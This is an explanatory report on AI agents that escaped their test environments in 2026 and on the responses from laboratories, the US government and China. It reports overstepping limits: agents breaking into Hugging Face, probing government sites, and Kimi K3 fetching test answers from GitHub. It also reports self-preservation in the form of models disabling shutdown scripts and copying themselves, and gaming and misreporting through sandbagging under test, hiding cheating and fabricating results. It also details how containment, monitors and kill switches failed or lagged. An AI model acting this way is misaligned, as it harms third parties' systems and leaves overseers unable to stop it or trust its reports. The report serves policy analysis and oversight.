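On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions during the summer while collecting information from federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, adds a more serious allegation. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

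In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this less serious than the July break-in, though it happened after the company had spent two months strengthening its defences against this kind of escape.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later.

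Stopping the agent took much longer, about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off an alert of the highest severity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was that severe, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed.

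### Two pauses

OpenAI paused work twice because of these events. The first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

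During the pause, OpenAI separated its research computers more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that this work requires. A developer that skipped this safety measure could run more experiments on the same machines and gain an advantage over its competitors.

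The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, the first the company had placed there. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released Astra within days. By 11 September so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

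The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected training run after the escape of 20 September, then decided to halt training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October. It applied to internal work, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services continued. The affected run will not restart. The training had already penalised this kind of escape, according to the Beijing newspaper, so OpenAI planned a new run with further measures to correct the model's behaviour.

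Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted some training. Fortune (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

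These pauses were voluntary. Firstpost reported that in February Anthropic had removed its promise to delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls. Anthropic paused six months later, which suggests that a company can pause without such a promise. But without one, outsiders have no written standard for judging whether it should have paused sooner or for longer.

### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

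On 18 November, OpenAI set out its new system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. The fullest news account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
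| Research | Isolated test environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | The model's trained behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' own tasks | The model's trained behaviour, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models constantly try to break through these layers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically.

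A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It does this where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in an experiment's code. If the Control Room itself fails, the most advanced research models stop as well. This is an improvement on September, when a halt took hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so an agent can keep running while staff decide whether an alert is serious.

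OpenAI is strictest at the research stage because models at that stage have not finished their safety training and may work in very large groups. It once set 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on a model's trained behaviour alone to prevent harm during research.

That makes the second stage the weakest part of the plan. Once employees use a model in their everyday work, it has access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. The company tests the model's behaviour first and monitors everything the model does, but a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly at work. A rogue agent at this stage would already have much of the access that the July agents had to break in to get.

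OpenAI also wants to write a safety case for each training run, the kind of document used in aviation and nuclear power to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new generation of models can behave in ways its developers did not foresee. September's escape supports that caution, since OpenAI had already made a safety case of some kind for the run and one of that case's main assumptions was wrong.

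### The calls for a slowdown

The incidents strengthened Anthropic's earlier argument that the leading laboratories should create a way to slow or pause training together, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Anthropic was concerned about AI speeding up its own development, according to Fudan University, and cited an unreleased model that had made code run 52 times faster in one benchmark. After the break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a moderate slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

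Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI, and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. OpenAI has since promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

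Not all supporters of a slowdown want a fixed delay. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. This avoids an arbitrary date, but someone still has to decide when a model has met the standard, and at present the company that wants to release the model makes that decision.

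The most practical objection is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that continue. Siddiqui notes that agreement among them may be difficult. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time, partly because of market pressure. A joint pause would spread the burden, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Each company would also have to trust that the others had really stopped, since training takes place on private computers and customers see no difference.

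A pause by a few American companies would also leave other developers, including those in China, free to continue. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If so, a short pause cannot prevent such agents from existing. It could still give likely victims time to fix their systems, and it would keep the developers with the strongest models from making the problem worse before they can contain it.

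The companies' motives are also open to question. OpenAI called for caution while it was selling its first Critical model and running short of computing power to serve customers. This doesn't show that the safety concerns were false. OpenAI's pauses delayed its own research at what it described as great cost, and it published embarrassing details that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. But OpenAI could end the pauses whenever it liked.

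To address this problem, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that run models, and users to secure the systems they control. To slow development, it proposes that the laboratories act collectively and that governments change the laboratories' incentives and make monitoring easier. It promises to give the details later.

### What the federal measures cover

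President Trump signed the main federal measure of 2026 on advanced AI, an executive order, on 2 June. That was seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so the order was not a response to the escapes. Its classified tests of hacking ability help judge how much damage a criminal or a rogue agent could do with a model, but not whether the model would attack anyone without instructions.

The order would have done little about the Hugging Face incident. It provides for voluntary government access to models before their release, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity. The break-in happened while OpenAI was running the same general kind of test that the order promotes. More testing for hacking ability creates more chances for an escape unless the testers can contain the model, and the British institute's experience shows that government testers can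 also fail to do so.

Like an executive order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 can change what the government buys, tests or uses, but it cannot by itself require a private laboratory to stop a training run or report an escape.

The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 was binding because it rested on export-control law. It was meant to keep foreigners from obtaining or misusing a powerful American model, not to prevent a model from escaping its tests. It applied to foreign nationals in general, not only Chinese ones. But if Fable 5 had broken out of a test environment in California and attacked an American hospital, with only American staff involved, Anthropic would not have violated the restriction.

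All three measures treat advanced AI mainly as a national security issue, and none sets a rule for how an agent must behave or how a developer must contain it. CAISI's voluntary work on agent standards comes closer to setting such rules. Biden's revoked order had at least required developers to report on their most powerful models.

California's SB 53 mentions models that escape their developers' control, but it would probably not have forced OpenAI to report the July break-in. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause on deceptive models doesn't require injury, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether it applied. The state would be more likely to get such information from the law's regular summaries of risks from internal models, but more slowly and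 in less detail.

### Who can stop a dangerous system

When a model is unreleased, only its developer's staff can act within minutes. At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams receive the alerts and can pause a run. An internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the system. Someone in this chain could stop a dangerous model even if the chief executive wanted to continue, but they all belong to the organisation that stands to lose by stopping.

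No federal agency has a general power to order a halt. A court could issue an injunction, but someone would first have to know about the danger and sue, and even an urgent hearing takes far longer than an agent needs to enter a network. Criminal law is also a poor fit, because the main federal law against hacking requires intent and no person at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to break into anything. A victim such as Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which would give developers a reason to be careful but would come after the harm.

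California can enforce some of the companies' promises. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the disclosure requirement in SB 53, which also obliges the company to follow the framework. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a second policy, the Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond what the law requires. California would have a much harder time enforcing a rule, such as the 35-second limit, that appears only in a voluntary document.

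Outsiders also depend heavily on the companies to learn of incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruder and might have gone public whatever OpenAI did, though it may not have been able to prove whose agent it was. But without Anthropic's review, the public and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered might never have known about the intrusions. Anthropic started that review only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

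OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, was also incomplete. It described agents fixated on a test but omitted the warnings staff had seen since May. These appeared in the report of 26 August, along with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the investigation, but it could have refused. Under the November rules, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if staff disagree, the safety advisory group decides. This protects against one manager hiding an incident, but not against a shared decision to hide it.

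Voluntary disclosure has worked better than sceptics might have expected. Both companies published details that damaged their reputations, and OpenAI's example led a competitor to look for similar failures. But the arrangement is fragile, because a company that reports its escapes attracts lawsuits, hostile headlines and demands for regulation, while one that never checks its records looks safer. A legal duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was injured, would remove much of the advantage of staying silent.

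The elections of 3 November 2026 made such a law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could subpoena internal records and question executives under oath instead of waiting for companies to volunteer their accounts. They could not order a laboratory to stop training, which would take a statute. As the newsletter Transformer points out in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), a strong AI bill would still need President Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

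## China's debate over loss of control, July to December 2026

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He had told the Politburo much of this in April 2025, but this time he explicitly linked the measures to loss of control. Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in the day before, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the intruders until four days after the speech, so Xi was not responding to OpenAI.

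*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the speech alongside earlier Chinese statements. MIRI is an American group that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and it picked statements that suggest China wants to cooperate. Over the following months, Chinese officials described the danger in more detail but rejected American proposals to respond to it by slowing down.

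### Officials name the risk

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, said that cases in which models had escaped their test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", according to the Reuters investigation *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). She did not name the companies involved, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of such escapes over the summer.

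The state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. In an article of 13 September he wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China Daily reports that he also warned of hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours cheaply. In both cases a person directs the AI, so the system he wants is at most partly about loss of control.

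TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework the next day, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the framework under CAC guidance with research institutes and companies. The Party and the State Council issued a guideline on 9 October. Ministries and local governments answer to both bodies, so the guideline carries more political weight than anything TC260 publishes, though it creates no new duties for companies by itself.

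China may eventually pass a law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

### Framework 3.0 on agents

The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies also have a commercial reason to follow it, because it will help them win users' trust. TC260 still calls innovation and development the first priority.

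TC260 names four risks of agents, and the Beijing traveller's trip can illustrate each of them:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the developer gives it too much access. An agent that needs only the railway app can also open her work email.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands the goal or drifts away from it, or an attacker diverts it. Asked for a cheap weekend, it books a hotel two hours outside the city.
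- **Use of tools.** An attacker hijacks a tool or contaminates its answers. A false price feed persuades the agent that an expensive room is a bargain.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps things it should delete or remembers them wrongly, or an attacker plants or steals memories. A planted note that she loves the dishonest hotel could influence every later trip.

Most of these were already familiar from the Doubao phone and OpenClaw. Memory deserves more attention than it had received, because a hidden instruction on a web page affects the current task, while one that reaches the agent's memory can keep affecting what the agent does for months.

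TC260 comes closest to the American idea of a rogue agent elsewhere in the document, in a list of flaws in models themselves. It says a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities and refuse orders. In version 1.0, TC260 put AI acquiring outside resources at the end of a list of ethical risks, as a future possibility. In version 3.0, it describes this behaviour as a defect of present technology and cites reported cases as evidence.

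A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour lists the cases. Some models ordered to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a better assessment. Others used flaws in their test environment to break out and enter real outside systems to get a higher score. TC260 names no companies, but the last description fits OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

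TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety tests work and whether people can control and interrupt a system. Unreliable tests are a particular problem for China because its filing procedure relies on testing before launch. A model that can recognise the provincial officials' test accounts could behave well during their tests and differently with other users.

A second box covers cyberattacks that agents carry out on their own. Companies have enabled agents to go online, run programs and change files. If a model's reasoning produces a bad plan, and its isolation and monitoring are weak, the agent can act on the plan directly. TC260 adds in the main text that an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack without any prompting, and that in severe cases this could cause a large security incident without warning. This fairly describes the American break-ins,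 in which the agents were trying to do well on a test.

The most far-reaching warning is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development as models learn to improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what they can foresee and control. The concern resembles the one behind Anthropic's call for a joint slowdown. TC260 does not propose a slowdown, but it does propose studying common international norms for catastrophic AI risks.

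Chinese laboratories may be closer to this kind of self-improvement than foreigners assume. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Western observers underestimate Chinese progress partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

#### The agent appendix and the problem of testing

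Agents also have their own appendix, a framework for managing their risks. It fills nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the appendices on grading risks and on trustworthy AI combined. TC260 still grades systems by risk, as in version 2.0, and matches the safeguards to the grade, so an agent that books trains for one family would need lighter safeguards than one that handles refunds for a national railway. The framework also divides the work of managing risks among those who develop a model, those who build it into a product, those who run the product and those who use it.

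All this depends on testing agents well. After the launch, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Another official quoted in the article said the plan is for companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. In January, CAICT had similarly called the industry's defences exploratory and asked for a systematic framework.

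### Would quotas and an off switch be enough?

According to Geopolitechs, American experts imagine agents that trade online, bet on prediction markets or buy more resources on grey markets. Many Chinese experts still reply that quotas, credit ceilings, limited permissions and an off switch would stop such agents.

This argument is a strong answer to the idea that a clever program can do anything. It also suits a country that wants agents in hospitals and factories soon, because engineers can already build quotas and permissions. But it assumes that these limits hold, and the behaviour that TC260 and OpenAI reported casts some doubt on each of them.

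| Limit | What it denies the agent | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Computing quota | Machines to run on | OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers |
| Credit ceiling | Money for outside services | The same agents used accounts at other online services |
| Permissions | Access to other systems | Models used configuration flaws to leave isolation |
| Shutdown | Any further action | Models changed or disabled a shutdown script |

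A quota covers only the resources its owner controls. OpenAI had set no limits on Hugging Face's machines, so the agents in July had none to exceed there. A credit ceiling has the same weakness if the agent can use someone else's account.

Despite the shutdown cases, the experts are right that a company can still switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. Disabling a script blocks one method of shutdown, but an operator can still cut the power or have the data centre's own software end the job. TC260 gives no example of a model that kept running after either step, and OpenAI's agents stopped once staff acted.

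An off switch also depends on people knowing when to use it, so it is much less useful against a system that hides its misbehavior. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), by the local Shandong broadcaster 青州广电, reports on the first briefing by the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI, published on 21 September. The panel found that the agents in the July incident had deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

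Open models are a bigger problem for this argument, and the best-known Chinese models are open. A company such as Moonshot cannot cap or shut down the copies that other people run. TC260 acknowledges part of this problem, noting that users can remove open models' safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. The experts' case is therefore stronger for closed models like OpenAI's than for the open models that Chinese companies release.

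#### Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi

Several prominent Chinese scholars take loss of control more seriously. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Party newspaper People's Daily in July that it was the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and harm to society at large. He added that loss of control had already begun to emerge, according to a translation by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy. Since the Party's own newspaper published the interview, the subject is clearly open for discussion.

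Xue worries most about AI that repeatedly improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it might become. He said humanity must avoid reaching that point and keep ultimate control. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, he described this danger but did not endorse a pause.

His concern exposes a gap in the argument from quotas. An agent that books trains needs little computing power, and its owner can easily cap it. But a laboratory that uses AI to develop better AI must give the system a lot of computing power and access to its own code. "Unlimited resources" is still an exaggeration there, but much less of one than for a phone assistant.

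Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, two scientists who help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with Xue, go further. MIRI quotes Yao's June 2025 warning that models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

These scholars and the sceptics disagree partly because they are discussing different systems. The sceptics mainly mean agents that a business might deploy this year, which permissions and spending limits are mostly enough to control. Yao and Zeng mean systems more capable than any person, which might get around such limits in ways nobody had thought of. The July incident falls between these cases, because the agents were far from superintelligent but still got past limits that a leading laboratory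 had thought sufficient.

### Deception by agents running on Chinese models

Baptista and Chen examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their environment. They found no evidence that such an agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures.

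The clearest numbers come from a March 2026 experiment by researchers at Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and the security company 360. Agents competed for customers' contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent received an accurate description of its product and the customer's needs, then wrote a bid. The researchers counted the sessions in which an agent made at least one false claim.

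| Model | Developer | Sessions with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | Alibaba | 88 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 84 percent |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot | 88 percent |

The researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds and bid again. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models. (The researchers must have measured this rise differently from the figures in the table, since adding 20 points to any of those would exceed 100 percent.) American models in the same test gave similar results.

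A tender rewards exaggeration, so these rates don't measure how often an agent lies when it has nothing to gain. But real tenders reward exaggeration too, and tendering is one of the nineteen areas in which the Implementation Opinions promote agents. The second round is more worrying because if lying wins contracts, an agent that learns from experience will learn to lie, even if nobody wants it to.

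Another study, first published in December 2025, gave 11 agents on Chinese and American models tasks with broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents on models from both countries guessed the answer, substituted a different source, simulated the results or made up files instead of honestly reporting that they could not finish. An office worker who received such a file would have no obvious reason to check it. The Implementation Opinions protect the user's right to make the final decision, but that right is of little use when the user is judging a false report.

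Stan (2026) reports in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* that some agents running on Chinese models also copied themselves in tests. In a real escape, a copy could keep running after the original was shut down, but a copy inside a test environment still needs an outside machine to run it. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were present. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saw "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He did not think the Chinese examples were particularly dangerous yet, but he expects the same misbehaviour to become harder to deal with as agents improve.

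The tests are good evidence that deception does not depend on which country built the model. This weakens the case of anyone in Beijing who regards rogue agents as an American problem, and equally of anyone in Washington who thinks Chinese models are uniquely untrustworthy. The tests are weaker evidence about escapes, because breaking into a server takes far more skill than inflating a sales pitch.

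### How Kimi K3 got the answers

The closest Chinese parallel to the American escapes involved Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July. On 7 August the American company Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of an environment meant to test its hacking skills. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！* (2026), from a Chinese business newspaper, describes what happened:

1. K3 examined the network and found that it could not reach most websites.
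2. It discovered that GitHub, a site where developers store code, still worked. The environment allowed a few sites so that software packages could update.
3. It used an ordinary command to download the official code for the test.
4. It read the answers in the downloaded files.

Frontier Security ran the test in an environment that came from the UK's AI Security Institute. K3 did not have to break anything to reach GitHub, and it attacked no other system. Headlines made the episode sound more dramatic. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes an escape from a British government testing environment.

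Frontier Security blamed K3's lack of internal safeguards, while the institute blamed how the tester had set up the environment. Both explanations can be true, since the open connection explains how K3 got the answers and the lack of safeguards explains why it took them. OpenAI's agents had sought the same thing in July, but they broke into a company to get it. Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper.

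K3 may have done less harm partly because it was worse at hacking. The newspaper reports that Chinese models as a group scored clearly below the leading American ones in authoritative tests of cyberattack skills. The American and British governments had tested K3's hacking skills early on. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, included a test of whether the model could turn a known flaw into a complete working attack.

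### What Chinese developers say and do

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, but none answered Reuters' questions about the deception studies. Z.ai, another leading developer, did not reply either. It had earlier promised to welcome scrutiny after an incident that led it to review its security.

DeepSeek has been franker in its research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might not yet be advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were discussing. He said they might have to move faster before they could "also feel the risks". He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its dangers.

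Xu may be right that stronger models make the problem worse, but China has little time to prepare. In July, CAC officials told a foreign diplomat that K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. If that was correct, Chinese developers could expect to match July's best American models between October 2026 and January 2027. Their agents would then be roughly capable of breaking into another company, which Xu assumes they cannot yet do.

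#### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot took the most concrete precaution by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. This method suits an open model better than most precautions do, because anyone who downloads the model can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to add later, although a determined attacker with suitable data could train the model on it. Moonshot made the change to hinder criminals, and it does not make the model more likely to obey its instructions. It would still limit the damage if the model misbehaved, because a rogue agent that is bad at hacking has fewer ways to escape.

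Chinese developers like to point out that open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. Security teams have to study malicious code, and a closed model may refuse to help because it cannot distinguish them from attackers.

#### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese companies have not published anything like OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their break-ins. Reuters notes that Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny than American developers, and that no whistleblowers or senior executives have called for a slowdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that outsiders do not know whether China has had a similar incident, because companies might not disclose one.

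The lack of known escapes may mean that Chinese agents have stayed inside their limits because they are weaker, or that some have got out without anyone noticing or announcing it. Escapes can easily go unnoticed, as Anthropic found its break-ins only after searching its old records. No major Chinese developer has announced a similar search.

Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not adopted the idea, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will audit open models. Researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, and much of the evidence on deception came from such studies. They cannot do the same with unreleased models or a company's internal tests, which is where most of the American break-ins occurred.

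### Why Beijing spoke of fearmongering

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. Beijing dismissed some of that month's American warnings as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke, and Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a Cold War tactic. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su described AI as a core capability for China's sovereignty.

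The timing gave Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. A general slowdown while China was a few months behind could preserve the American lead, and the companies asking for it would be those in the lead. The United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists such export controls as a risk to AI's supply chain and also discusses models escaping human control. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and national security, so this combination is less odd in Chinese than it looks in English.

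American arguments for a slowdown sometimes presented China as the threat. An interviewer on Chinese state television told viewers that an American technology executive had called for slower development and also described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security, according to a CCTV News transcript. A Chinese official who heard both claims could easily conclude that the executive wanted a slowdown to keep China from taking the lead.

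History may also make a pause harder for China to accept. Xue Lan said that Europe and the United States went through the first industrial revolutions and remember how painful they were, whereas the technologies were already mature when they reached China. When his interviewer suggested that China's collective memory was shaped more by a fear of falling behind, Xue agreed that the concern existed.

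The Chinese government's documents suggest that it considers the danger of losing control of AI real. TC260 described models breaking out of tests and resisting shutdown in the same month that others in China accused Americans of spreading fear. The two positions are consistent if Beijing objects mainly to the remedy and to who proposed it. President Trump dismissed the warnings to protect the American lead, according to The Straits Times, so Amodei's proposal had little support from either government.

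China prefers to discuss common rules in bodies where it has more influence. At the Shanghai conference, Xi called for a global framework based on consensus, and 29 countries, mostly developing ones, responded to a Chinese initiative. Framework 3.0 gives a leading role to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China launched. Singapore has been considering an invitation to join. Xue presents the organisation as a complement to the United Nations. The organisation could help spread standards for agents, but without the United States it cannot bind the laboratories whose agents escaped in July.

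### The dialogue with Washington

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. According to Pekingnology, they planned to meet in mid-September for their first dedicated talks on AI safety since Trump returned to office. Xi visited Washington later in September and discussed AI with Trump. Xi repeated that people must keep AI under their control, and said both countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good".

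The main known result is a new channel through which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. It could help in a case like the Hugging Face break-in with the countries reversed. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory entered an American hospital's network, officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt message from Beijing, with enough technical detail for them to verify it, could keep them from retaliating for an accident.

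Thorbecke doubts that the channel will work well in a crisis. When an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. The new channel is also used only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke would like companies and researchers in the two countries to exchange information directly, since they understand the technology better than regulators do.

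A more basic limit is that a government can pass on only what it knows. In July even OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing. A Chinese laboratory might tell the CAC about an escape privately, but Framework 3.0 cannot require it to. The channel would be much more useful if the law required developers in both countries to report break-ins.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden set a precedent for a narrower agreement when they publicly agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That commitment was easier to make than one about agents would be, because neither government wanted to let AI make that decision and neither had to restrain a commercial industry. A promise to keep agents inside their test environments would require each government to check on companies it is counting on to win the race.

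## How fast agents and robots reached users, by December 2026

China gets humanoid robots to the public faster than the United States does, and builds far more of them. The case for a Chinese lead is much weaker for agents and driverless taxis, which American companies launched first, and for the amount of useful work that humanoids do. Commentators often say that China is faster with AI products in general, and the Council on Foreign Relations made a version of this argument about OpenClaw in the spring of 2026.

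### Launch dates for agents

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) accompanied the January 2025 launch of Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. Manus, then still in Beijing, followed in March. In July OpenAI merged Operator with a research tool to make ChatGPT Agent. It was slow, and PC Gamer mocked it in *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025) for managing one complicated cupcake order an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users to give it only the access it needed. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) dates shopping inside ChatGPT to September 2025, more than three months before people could shop through Alibaba's Qwen.

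| Date | Agent | First users | What it does without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Americans paying $200 a month | Browses and fills in forms |
| March 2025 | Manus | People with an invitation | Works through long office tasks |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Paying subscribers | Browses, runs code, writes documents |
| December 2025 | Doubao phone (ByteDance) | 30,000 buyers in China | Operates other companies' apps, up to payment |
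| January 2026 | Qwen shopping (Alibaba) | Users of a free app in China | Searches and prepares orders |
| March 2026 | QClaw (Tencent) | OpenClaw users on WeChat | Whatever its owner's permissions allow |
| 8 September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Americans, with a free tier | "Low-risk" tasks and those the user has already authorised |
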